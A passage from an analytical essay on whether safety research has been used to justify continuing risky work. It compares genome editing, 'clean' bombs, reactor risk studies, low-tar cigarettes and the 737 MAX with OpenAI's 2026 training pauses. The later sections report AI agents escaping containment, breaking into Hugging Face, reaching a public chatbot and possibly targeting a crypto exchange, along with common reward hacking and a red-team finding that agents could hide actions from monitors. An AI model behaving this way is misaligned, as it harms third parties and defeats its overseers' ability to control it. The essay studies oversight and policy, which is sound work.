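- The purpose must be to prevent a serious disease, by editing a gene that strongly contributes to it.
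- The edit must produce a version of the gene that is already common and associated with ordinary health.
- Researchers must have credible evidence about the risks and benefits.
- The trial must have rigorous oversight, as much transparency as patients' privacy allows, and plans to follow the health of later generations.

The committee also wanted public discussion to continue, but unlike the summit organisers, it did not require broad agreement before a first trial. Critics thought this moved the debate from whether to allow heritable editing to how to do it. The committee thought that being cautious did not have to mean banning it.

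In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Their father had HIV, and He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that helps most strains of the virus enter cells. Before the pregnancy, he had done some safety research, testing the method on mice, monkeys and human embryos and checking the twins' DNA for unintended changes.

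His application for ethical approval cited the National Academies' report as support for editing embryos to prevent serious disease. But the project clearly failed the committee's conditions. Doctors could already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm, so there was a reasonable alternative. The edits created new variants of CCR5 with unknown effects, rather than the natural form that protects some people from the virus, and one twin still had a working copy of the gene. The project was also largely secret.

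The timing suggests that the report did not prompt the project. Chinese investigators concluded that He began organising it in June 2016, eight months before the report appeared. The report may have given him more confidence or helped him persuade colleagues, but he had apparently already chosen his goal. His own safety research also seems to have made little difference, since he went ahead despite signs that the editing had not worked as intended. The investigators also concluded that he had used forged ethics papers, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

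Those who wrote and sponsored the report rejected He Jiankui's reading of it. After hearing him speak at a second summit in Hong Kong, Charo called the work "misguided, premature, unnecessary and largely useless". The summit's organisers, including her, said that it had an inadequate medical purpose, a poor design and too little transparency. The presidents of two of the National Academies agreed that he had acted irresponsibly, but conceded that scientists needed more specific standards. The conditions were clear enough to condemn the project afterwards, but he had not been required to convince any independent body beforehand.

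The organisers still thought it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials. Others feared that this would encourage more people to try. In March 2019, Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and colleagues published *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* in *Nature*. The 18 signatories included the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, as well as Paul Berg, 45 years after his letter on recombinant DNA. David Baltimore had also signed Berg's letter, but he chaired the Hong Kong organising committee, which had not called for a moratorium.

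Lander and colleagues proposed that countries ban all clinical uses of heritable gene editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years, while laboratory research continued. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, allowed time for international discussion, openly examined the technical and ethical case, and established that its people broadly agreed. A safety breakthrough alone would therefore not end the moratorium in any country. NIH supported the proposal, but governments did not adopt it as a binding global agreement.

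## How were "safer" bombs, reactors, cigarettes and airliners used to argue for carrying on?

The biologists held back before they argued about going ahead, but people in other fields have used the promise of a safer product to avoid stopping at all. American weapons scientists did this with nuclear tests in the 1950s, and the nuclear power and tobacco industries later did something similar. By contrast, regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months and made Boeing fix specific faults before the plane carried passengers again.

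### The clean bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, to set off fusion, the joining of light ones. Fission produces most of the radioactive debris that comes down as fallout, so a bomb that gets a larger share of its energy from fusion produces less fallout for its size. The Atomic Energy Commission, which developed American nuclear weapons, called such bombs "clean". Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, announced progress towards them in July 1956.

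By the following spring, public fear of fallout had helped make a halt in testing achievable. Hewlett and Holl's *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* reports that on May 25, 1957, President Eisenhower agreed to offer a twelve-month suspension, after which tests would resume unless there was an agreement on inspection. On June 14, the Soviet Union proposed a moratorium of two or three years and, for the first time, offered to accept inspection posts on its territory.

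Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller, the physicists who founded the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, then went to Washington. On June 20, Lawrence told a congressional committee that if testing stopped, the United States would have to fight with weapons that would needlessly kill 50 million people. Four days later, in a forty-minute meeting, the two men and their colleague Mark Mills told Eisenhower that failing to develop clean weapons could be a "crime against humanity", that inspectors could not reliably police a test ban, and that the Soviet Union might secretly perfect a clean bomb while the United States obeyed the ban.

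Eisenhower answered that the United States could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms", but the visit affected him. He complained to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that Strauss and his friends made "it look like a crime to ban tests". On June 26, he told reporters that four or five more years of testing could produce an "absolutely clean bomb". He also spoke as if bombs with 96% less fallout already existed, which slightly exaggerated even the scientists' claims.

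In Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, the historian Gregg Herken collects technical objections that the percentage did not reflect. Herbert York, Livermore's own director, calculated that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard one, making it much too heavy for the missiles then planned. Norris Bradbury, who ran the rival laboratory at Los Alamos, had warned that cleaner bombs would be less powerful, and Strauss ignored him. Even a bomb with no fission would make the surrounding earth, air and water radioactive.

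A huge bomb also produces a lot of fallout even if only a small percentage of its energy comes from fission. The commission planned to demonstrate a clean bomb, code-named Pinon, to foreign observers in 1958. Some of its own officials objected that Pinon would release seventeen times as much fission debris as the Hiroshima bomb. Another feared that it would "unduly awe rather than mollify the observers". The commission cancelled the demonstration. *Declassified effects of nuclear weapons and other threats* (2006), a blog sympathetic to the clean bomb, considers its reasons weak.

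It is harder to say how much the argument delayed a test ban. Hewlett and Holl conclude that the scientists temporarily shook Eisenhower's commitment to one, but he did not give up on the negotiations. In October 1957 the physicist Isidor Rabi told Eisenhower that accepting Teller's and Lawrence's views had been a great mistake, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957). Rabi thought it a tragedy that the United States had not stopped testing before the Soviet Union tested its latest thermonuclear warhead.

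American tests stopped at the end of October 1958, sixteen months after the White House meeting. The clean bomb explains only part of that delay. The United States and the Soviet Union still disagreed about inspection, and Eisenhower's disarmament negotiator had angered the European allies by showing the Soviet delegation an unapproved proposal. In spring 1958, Eisenhower's science advisers decided it was pointless to recommend stopping before that year's Pacific tests, because the commission and the Pentagon would never agree. Strauss had opposed a separate test ban since at least 1955, arguing that the Soviet Union would cheat and catch up. The clean bomb gave him another reason for a position he already held, so his argument from it was partly rationalisation. It still mattered, because it gave Eisenhower, who was less committed to testing, a humane reason to continue.

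Most of the promised clean bombs never appeared. In 1958, the head of Pacific testing knew of no responsible military officer who had proposed converting the stockpile to clean bombs. According to State Department records, officials judged that that year's tests had met nearly all the important military requirements, but the United States still had no small clean weapons. A very large bomb, the B-41, entered service in both "clean" and "dirty" versions, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

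Small clean bombs might have made nuclear war more likely if they had worked. Sterling Cole, the congressman who arranged the White House meeting, wanted them for use in limited wars, and Dulles feared that more refined tactical weapons would make the eventual use of nuclear weapons inevitable. Countries might then have exploded more bombs, even if each one produced less fallout. The moratorium broke down in 1961, but in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. This treaty dealt with the problem of fallout from testing (National Security Archive, 2003) without anyone having to invent a cleaner bomb first.

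### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972, the Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk of accidents at American nuclear power plants. His team of about sixty people listed the ways in which pumps, valves, pipes and operators could fail, estimated how often each failure would happen, and combined the figures to get the chance of a serious accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had since taken over as regulator, published the final report in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, or WASH-1400.

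The team put the chance that a reactor's core would melt at about 1 in 20,000 per year. With a hundred reactors running, that means one meltdown every 200 years on average. Most meltdowns would kill nobody outside the plant, because the containment building would trap most of the radioactivity or the weather would be favourable.

Few people read the thousands of pages of analysis. Many more saw the executive summary, which compared reactors with familiar dangers:

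| Cause of death | Yearly risk to an individual |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2 million |
| Accidents at 100 reactors | 1 in 5 billion |

The summary also rated a reactor accident that killed a thousand people about as likely as a meteorite strike that killed as many. These comparisons counted only people who would die soon after an accident and left out later deaths from cancer, which were far more numerous in the full study's estimates. They also gave a single figure for a risk that the team knew only roughly.

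Supporters of nuclear power used the study in two political fights. In December 1975, Congress renewed a law that limited what the industry would have to pay after an accident. The following June, Californians rejected, by about two to one, a proposal that would have severely restricted nuclear plants. Both results might have been the same without the study, since the industry had many other arguments and a lot of money. Critics asked why companies needed protection from liability if accidents were so unlikely. The question was a good one because a cap on liability creates moral hazard in the strict sense.

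After prolonged criticism from scientists and members of Congress, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In September 1978, the group called Rasmussen's methods a real advance and urged the NRC to use them more. But it could not tell whether the estimated accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it concluded that Rasmussen's team had "greatly understated" the uncertainty. It also found that Rasmussen's executive summary described the study poorly and had lent itself to misuse.

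In January 1979, the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. On March 28, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped.

American commercial reactors had run for only about 400 reactor-years by then. If the estimate of 1 in 20,000 had been right, the chance of a meltdown in that time would have been about 2%. A single partial meltdown is a reason to doubt the estimate, though it can't prove it wrong.

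The accident also vindicated part of the study. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on. Lewis's group had urged the NRC to act on this finding. The study could have made reactors safer before 1979 if people had focused more on its list of weaknesses and less on its comparison with meteorites.

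### Filtered and low-tar cigarettes

Studies published in 1950 linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1953 researchers produced tumours in mice by painting tobacco tar on their skin. Tobacco companies responded by promising research and selling products that looked safer. In January 1954, they announced in hundreds of newspapers that they would fund a research committee, which then spent years suggesting that it was still an open question whether smoking caused cancer. They also sold filtered cigarettes, including Kent, an early brand whose filter contained asbestos. Filtered cigarettes rose from less than 1% of American sales in 1950 to about half by 1960.

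Many public health researchers also thought cigarettes could be made less harmful. If tar caused cancer and many smokers could not quit, cutting the tar seemed sensible. In 1966, the US Public Health Service concluded that the evidence strongly suggested cigarettes with less tar and nicotine would do less harm. The National Cancer Institute began a programme to develop such cigarettes in 1968, with advice from tobacco company scientists. Its head, Gio Gori, and his colleague Cornelius Lynch estimated in 1978 how many low-tar cigarettes would deliver the same dose as a couple of the old ones. Newspapers took this to mean that some cigarettes were nearly safe, and federal health officials disowned the conclusion.

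The official tar figures came from a machine that took one small puff a minute. By that measure, the average American cigarette fell from about 38 milligrams of tar in the mid-1950s to about 12 in the 1990s. Much of the drop came from tiny holes in the filter that let in air and diluted the smoke. But people smoke to get nicotine, so unlike the machine, they made up for a weaker cigarette by puffing harder and more often, smoking more cigarettes, or covering the holes with their lips or fingers.

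*Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar and Nicotine* (National Cancer Institute, 2001) reviewed fifty years of evidence and found no sign that changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. Earlier studies had found less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered or low-tar brands, but these people often differed from other smokers in other ways. Some of the studies also adjusted for the number of cigarettes smoked, which hid the effect of smoking more to compensate for the lower yields. A 2004 study of more than 900,000 Americans by Jeffrey Harris, Michael Thun and colleagues found similar lung cancer death rates among smokers of medium, low and very low tar brands. The rates were higher among smokers of unfiltered, high-tar cigarettes, so filters may have helped a little.

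This differs from the seat-belt studies, in which risk compensation was small. Addicted smokers seek a certain amount of nicotine each day, while drivers have no such need for danger. Most smokers were getting their usual dose from a cigarette they wrongly thought was weaker, not knowingly taking more risk.

Smokers also used low-tar brands as a reason not to quit, which is closer to the worry about AI. The tobacco company Lorillard used this reasoning to sell its True brand in the 1970s, with the line "I decided to either quit or smoke True. I smoke True." Using a national survey, Hilary Tindle and colleagues (2006) found that 37% of people who had switched to light cigarettes for their health had quit smoking by the time of the survey, compared with 53% of other people who had ever smoked. This doesn't show that switching kept people smoking, because those who found quitting hardest may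 have been the most likely to switch.

Tobacco companies had evidence of compensation in their own files by the 1970s. In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had deceived the public about light cigarettes. Congress then banned words such as "light" and "mild" on packets from 2010. The same law set a better test for any new claim of reduced risk. A company must show that its product, as people use it, significantly reduces harm to individual smokers and benefits the health of the whole population. Regulators must therefore consider people who might otherwise have quit or never started.

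### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a new Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. An automatic system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Boeing had not mentioned MCAS in the pilots' manual.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots how to respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. Officials judged that the warning to pilots made the risk acceptable for the few months the fix would take. On March 10, 2019, MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines plane, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX on March 11, European regulators on March 12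 and the FAA on March 13.

Regulators handled the grounding better than the decision to keep flying. On April 1, European regulators sent the FAA four conditions for letting the plane fly in Europe again. They would approve the design changes themselves, without delegating the work to Boeing, and carry out a wider review of the design. Investigators had to understand the two accidents well enough, and pilots had to be properly trained. Nobody yet knew whether Boeing's fix would meet these conditions.

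Boeing first expected to finish within weeks. But in June 2019, FAA pilots testing the new software in a simulator found a different fault, in which a failed computer chip could also push the nose down. Boeing had to redesign the system so that two flight computers checked each other. Later reviews found wiring that did not meet safety rules. Boeing's chief executive kept predicting that the plane would soon return, and the head of the FAA publicly told the company to stop. Boeing dismissed its chief executive in December.

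The FAA cleared the plane on November 18, 2020. MCAS now compared two sensors, could act only once each time they detected a problem, and could not overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls. Before a plane could carry passengers, its airline had to install the software, reroute the wiring, test the sensors and make a test flight. Pilots had to train in a simulator. FAA staff inspected each newly built plane, a job they had largely left to Boeing. Experts from NASA, the US Air Force and foreign regulators had reviewed parts of the work, and the public had commented on the proposed fixes. European regulators finished their own review two months later.

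Some of the victims' relatives still opposed the return, and complained that Boeing and the FAA had kept too much of the technical evidence secret. The regulators had also examined the plane's design closely, but their review covered only part of what could go wrong. No crash was traced to MCAS in the first four years after the MAX returned, but in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight. Nobody died, and the cause was a manufacturing failure, because workers at Boeing had not put back four bolts.

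### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who produced the evidence? | Who decided? | Did criteria come first? | What was left unmeasured? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Mostly scientists in the field | Those scientists, then NIH | Loosely, in the 1974 letter | How well altered bacteria would survive and spread | Work resumed under strict rules, which NIH later relaxed; no known epidemic |
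| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Gryphon Scientific, under contract to NIH | US health officials | No agreed level of acceptable risk | How often laboratory workers make mistakes | Funding resumed; a new halt followed in 2025 and a ban in 2026 |
| Heritable genome editing, 2018 | He Jiankui's team | He Jiankui | Yes, but nobody enforced them | Effects of the new gene variants | Twins born with edited genes; He went to prison |
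| Clean bomb, 1957–58 | Weapons laboratories | Eisenhower | No | Whether cleaner bombs would make nuclear war likelier | Testing went on until October 1958; few clean bombs entered service |
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | A team paid by the nuclear authorities | Regulators, Congress and voters | No | The true uncertainty, especially about human error | Reactors kept running; the NRC disowned the summary before Three Mile Island |
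| Low-tar cigarettes, 1950s–2001 | Tobacco companies and public researchers | Companies and smokers | No | What smokers actually inhaled, and who would have quit | No clear benefit to public health |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–20 | Boeing, with tests by regulators | The FAA and foreign regulators | Largely | Faults in Boeing's manufacturing | The plane returned with its known faults fixed |

Outcomes alone are a poor way to judge these decisions, because a reckless restart can turn out well. The return of the 737 MAX and the resumption of recombinant DNA research look the soundest, because both approvals covered only planes or experiments that met specific safety requirements. A MAX without the new software stayed on the ground, and experiments that needed weakened bacteria waited until those bacteria existed. By contrast, no supporter of further nuclear tests in 1957 proposed allowing only the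 tests that a clean bomb required.

The evidence also has to measure the danger that people were worried about. The machine measured tar accurately, but smokers needed to know what reached their lungs. The 96% figure described the make-up of a bomb and didn't measure how many people a nuclear war would kill. Each number was easy to quote and could falsely reassure people even if it was roughly correct. Rasmussen's team came closer to measuring the right thing, but whoever wrote the summary left out most of the expected deaths.

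It helps if someone with no stake in the answer can refuse permission. European regulators could keep the MAX out of European skies whatever Boeing or the FAA wanted, and the residents of Cambridge could have kept Harvard's riskier experiments on hold. Independent advice without that power is less useful. Lewis's group criticised the *Reactor Safety Study* well, but by then politicians had been quoting it for three years. Clear criteria are not enough on their own. He Jiankui ignored the conditions for editing human embryos, which were among the strictest in the table.

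As with the biology pauses, perhaps the most telling sign is whether a bad finding prolongs the halt. After FAA pilots found the second fault in 2019, the MAX stayed grounded for more than another year. By contrast, it is hard to name a result that would have persuaded Strauss to support a test ban.

These cases were chosen because they fit the question, so they can't show how often safety research leads people to carry on when they should stop. A fair count would include the many times when engineers made something safer, people went on using it and nothing went wrong, but few people write histories of those. It's also easier in hindsight to see which missing measurement mattered.

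The MAX is an encouraging example partly because its regulators had advantages that others may lack. They had two wrecks, flight recordings and a known cause, so they could write specific conditions, and they had decades of experience with similar planes. Most of the harms in the table, though not nuclear war or a laboratory-made epidemic, could also be corrected after they appeared, but too late for the people who had already died. Airlines could ground a plane, regulators could change the rules for reactors, and Congress could ban a misleading label. If an AI system's first serious failure could be catastrophic and irreversible, developers would need to set conditions at least as strict as those for the MAX without an earlier serious failure to learn from.

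## Has safety work already been cited as a reason to continue or restart AI training?

Opponents of a pause have cited progress in alignment since at least 2023, and OpenAI cited new safeguards when it restarted training in 2026. The OpenAI case is closer to the restarts in biology and aviation, because the company had stopped training and had to explain why it could resume.

### Alignment progress as an argument against a pause

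In a 2023 essay, Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the non-profit EleutherAI, argued that governments should not impose a pause on AI research, partly because alignment was "doing pretty well". Belrose wrote that training from human feedback had turned unruly language models into helpful assistants, and that newer methods, such as having models write critiques, looked promising for much stronger systems. Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could be substantially more aligned. Users could still trick it into breaking its rules, but Belrose considered this a separate problem, since even well-meaning people can be fooled.

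Belrose also thought a pause would damage alignment research. Researchers learn by trying ideas on real models and correcting what goes wrong, and a pause would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4. Before 2020, when they had nothing like a general-purpose AI to study, they worked mostly on theory and, in Belrose's view, achieved very little.

These are two different uses of safety research. The first argument is that good results show the danger is smaller than people fear. The second is that researchers need stronger models to get good results at all. Someone who thought alignment was going badly could make the second argument just as easily.

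The essay gave other reasons to oppose a pause. Belrose expected any realistic pause to leave out some countries and let computer chips keep improving. Better chips could make AI systems 16 times faster after ten years, so lifting the pause might cause a sudden and dangerous jump in ability. Belrose later argued that even a worldwide pause would do more harm than good, because the institutions needed to enforce it might lead to permanent tyranny. Worse alignment results would therefore have weakened Belrose's case but might not have changed the conclusion.

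The optimism about GPT-4 has proved a poor guide to later systems. GPT-4 mostly answered questions, but by 2026 companies were training agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted, was common in training and testing. Belrose's argument about learning from real models has held up better. OpenAI's staff learned a lot about how agents misbehave by testing new ones, although some of those tests also harmed other companies.

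### Alignment claims at model releases

Companies sometimes advertise alignment when they release a model. In November 2025, Anthropic called Claude Opus 4.5 "the most robustly aligned model we have released to date". This claim did not end a pause, because none was in force. It also only compared the model with Anthropic's earlier ones, so the model may still not be aligned well enough.

Anthropic made this point itself in April 2026, when it described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model by a wide margin, but also as probably the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner because people hire the skilled guide for harder climbs. In the terms used earlier, the risk per task had fallen, but exposure had grown. Anthropic also kept the model from general release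 because of its hacking ability, despite its good alignment results.

Politicians who want AI development to continue often don't mention alignment, and those who dismiss safety concerns don't need reassuring research results to make their case. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, for example, the American vice president, JD Vance, argued for AI's opportunities and dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

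A company can also cite safety research it has not done yet. The first main goal listed in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) includes building an automated AI researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem". This resembles Belrose's second argument. The argument could be right if stronger models help with alignment. But disappointing results hardly count against it because, by its logic, they only show that more research with those models is needed.

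### The Hugging Face incident and the first pause

In summer 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it did not intend to release. It ran them as agents in a closed environment, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. In July, agents reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently looking for material that would help them pass the tests. Thousands of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

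OpenAI had already stopped and restarted these tests once. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about the agents' activity, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 5, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI closed the weaknesses its staff had found and resumed the hacking tests on July 7. Agents reached the internet the next day by exploiting a different weakness, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed between July 11 and 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and disclosed the incident two days later.

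The company then stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks in which they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It let each task resume once it judged that task secure. In late July, it also began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) on its latest models intended for release.

OpenAI made the pause public on August 18, apparently after it had ended, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It described three kinds of safeguard:

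- **Security:** OpenAI isolated risky tasks more strictly from the internet and from its other systems.
- **Monitoring:** Detectors now inspected a model's internal activity as it worked and passed suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. After a top-priority alert, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered.
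- **Alignment:** OpenAI applied its existing alignment techniques at more stages of training, to discourage unsafe behaviour and make models more honest about their actions.

OpenAI had another reason to slow down in Astra, a model it was developing that had no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was able to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction. Many tasks involving Astra stayed on hold until they could meet the new security standard.

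OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run so that it could use smaller runs to check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". This condition was stricter than the one for the two-week pause because it covered the models' behavior as well as OpenAI's ability to contain them. OpenAI did not specify how much evidence would be enough. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

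### The second pause and the October restart

On September 20, an OpenAI agent that should have been offline reached a public chatbot during a test of its ability to search for information. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that this was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since announcing its August safeguards, and infers that the safeguards were insufficient. OpenAI acknowledged a gap in its network restrictions. It again paused training of its most advanced models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses).

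Four days after announcing the pause in training, OpenAI released a new model that it rated as critical for cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026), an article on Le Recul, a small French site that tests AI products.

OpenAI had at least stated its conditions for resuming before it knew whether it would meet them. The first was specific, since engineers can check whether they have closed a particular gap. The second required only more red-teaming, without specifying what result would be good enough. Berg's 1974 letter on recombinant DNA was similarly vague. Neither of OpenAI's conditions mentioned alignment.

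On September 28, with the pause still in force, OpenAI published broader guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which propose that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls these an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

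The guidelines would still make it harder to restart training on the basis of one reassuring result. As the Chinese journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a safety case should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone from a different team must look for flaws in the argument, estimate the risk separately and write a dissenting report, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff do not respond to a priority alert in time, training stops automatically. A new security flaw that might undermine a safety case also triggers a plan to pause every run that relies on that case.

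The dissenting report and the vetoes could stop an enthusiastic team from ignoring bad news. But the people with vetoes all work for the company, and its finances depend on training better models. OpenAI would also hold the senior leaders in charge of a training run responsible for the run's safety case in their performance reviews, which could help if safety counts enough there.

OpenAI restarted training on October 1, eleven days after the breach and three days after publishing the guidelines, which it was still putting into practice. It is unclear whether the restart went through a full dissent and review. The public learned of it on October 23. The restart covered reinforcement learning and the company's internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

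OpenAI gave its reasons for resuming training in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had moved frontier model training offline, added several layers of isolation and used its strongest models to attack the new defences. These attacks revealed previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One flaw was in a data-compression tool that many other organisations use, so the work had some benefit outside OpenAI.

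By then OpenAI had stopped and restarted some of its work three times:

| What stopped | Main fixes | When it restarted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests, July 5–6 | Closed the weaknesses that staff had found | July 7 | Agents reached the internet on July 8 and later broke into Hugging Face |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models, from late July | Stricter isolation, wider monitoring, more alignment training | After two weeks | An agent reached a public chatbot on September 20 |
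| Training and internal use of the most advanced models, September | Offline training, more layers of isolation, red-teaming by AI agents | October 1 | OpenAI disclosed the restart on October 23 |

### Containment is not alignment

The work that OpenAI cited in October was almost all containment, which can protect people from a model without showing that the model is trustworthy. In August OpenAI had also cited alignment work, but it mainly listed techniques that it was applying more widely, without results to show that the models had become trustworthy.

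OpenAI's October post notes that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training, which is a reason to contain them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, similarly matches safeguards to the stage of development. OpenAI contains models during research, tests their alignment when its own staff begin to use them, and adds protections against misuse when it releases them to the public.

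This is a reasonable way to organise the work, and containment can partly justify a restart. An agent that cannot reach anything valuable will do much less damage if it behaves badly. Researchers also need to run a misaligned model somewhere to study and correct it. In August, OpenAI prioritised safety and alignment work when moving tasks into its more secure environments, so restarting some of its research helped with the problem that had caused the pause.

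But the containment argument applies only while the model is contained. Customers want agents that can use the internet, so releasing the model removes much of the protection that made training it acceptable. A journalist or legislator who hears that OpenAI has made training "safe" could easily miss this limit.

Containment also has to work on future models. OpenAI sensibly tested its defences with its strongest models, but the training is meant to produce stronger ones. Axios reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Partial containment of this kind can also encourage rivals to race, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

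The flaws that the red-teaming uncovered are also ambiguous evidence. OpenAI has fixed them, which improved its defences. But a search that keeps finding serious flaws suggests that there are others, and the number found is a poor guide to how many remain. It would be more reassuring if further attacks of similar strength had failed after the fixes.

### Who judged the fixes adequate?

OpenAI itself appears to have made both decisions to resume training. According to its August incident report, its fixes went through its usual safety governance. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's safety leaders, assesses safeguards and advises management. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. OpenAI calls the committee's oversight independent. The committee is more removed from the training teams than managers are, but it is still part of the organisation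 it oversees.

OpenAI was confident in the August monitoring partly because it had reconstructed the July incident itself and concluded that the new system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may well be true, but it is easier to show that a system would have caught a known failure than to show that it will catch a new one.

Outside organizations examined parts of the problem. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its main findings about the July incident and identify improvements. Researchers from the non-profits METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, carried out two investigations.

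For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved in July. They did not assess the later fixes. In the online discussion of the report, one reader objected to calling it independent, because OpenAI could remove material and could refuse the researchers access in future. The report states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. This answers the concern about hidden cuts better than the concern about future access, because the prospect of losing access could influence researchers even if OpenAI removed nothing.

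The second investigation was more relevant to the restart. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an exercise from July 21 to August 11 in which one person from each organisation looked for ways around OpenAI's monitoring. The two had access to OpenAI's internal code and interviewed about a dozen staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. But they tested the system as it stood on or before July 21 and did not evaluate the changes OpenAI was making at the time.

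OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using. The organisations had not verified this when they published their findings on October 22, three weeks after training had resumed. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details, according to 凤凰网's *外部评估人员发现OpenAI内部监控系统漏洞* (2026). The exercise probably improved the safeguards, and OpenAI says it did, but the organisations did not confirm that the safeguards were good enough for training to resume.

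No outside organisation appears to have confirmed the August or October fixes before the restarts, though OpenAI has since agreed to let some assessors work inside the company. With the Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, regulators tested the fix themselves and could refuse to let the plane fly again. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and was still reviewing what else the agents had done.

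### Did the safety work do more harm than good?

The case against this is that OpenAI twice fixed the problems it knew about, decided it could continue, and then had another escape. Without the August safeguards, OpenAI might have kept its models idle for longer, and the September breach might not have happened.

The safeguards seem to have influenced which tasks restarted. OpenAI kept tasks on hold if they did not yet meet the new standard, and the August announcement mentions great costs and delays. The company paused again after the September breach. Bad results therefore sometimes prolonged a halt, which suggests that OpenAI's safety argument was more than a rationalisation.

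But some evidence suggests that OpenAI would have resumed without such extensive safeguards. In June, its staff let a test continue after an alert, and in July they resumed testing within two days of finding a serious breach, after fairly narrow repairs. Public attention and angry victims made it harder to proceed this way after the Hugging Face incident, but the company also had strong commercial reasons to keep training. If it would have resumed by mid-August anyway, the safeguards were a clear improvement, because without them its models would have trained with weaker isolation and less monitoring.

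The breaches offer modest evidence that the safeguards helped. In July, hundreds of agents took part in an attack on another company, while the known escape in September involved one agent and a chatbot. However, the July agents were taking hacking tests and the September agent was searching for information, so the difference may be due as much to the task as to the safeguards. The September breach may also have been larger than it looked. Kahn reports that the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20.

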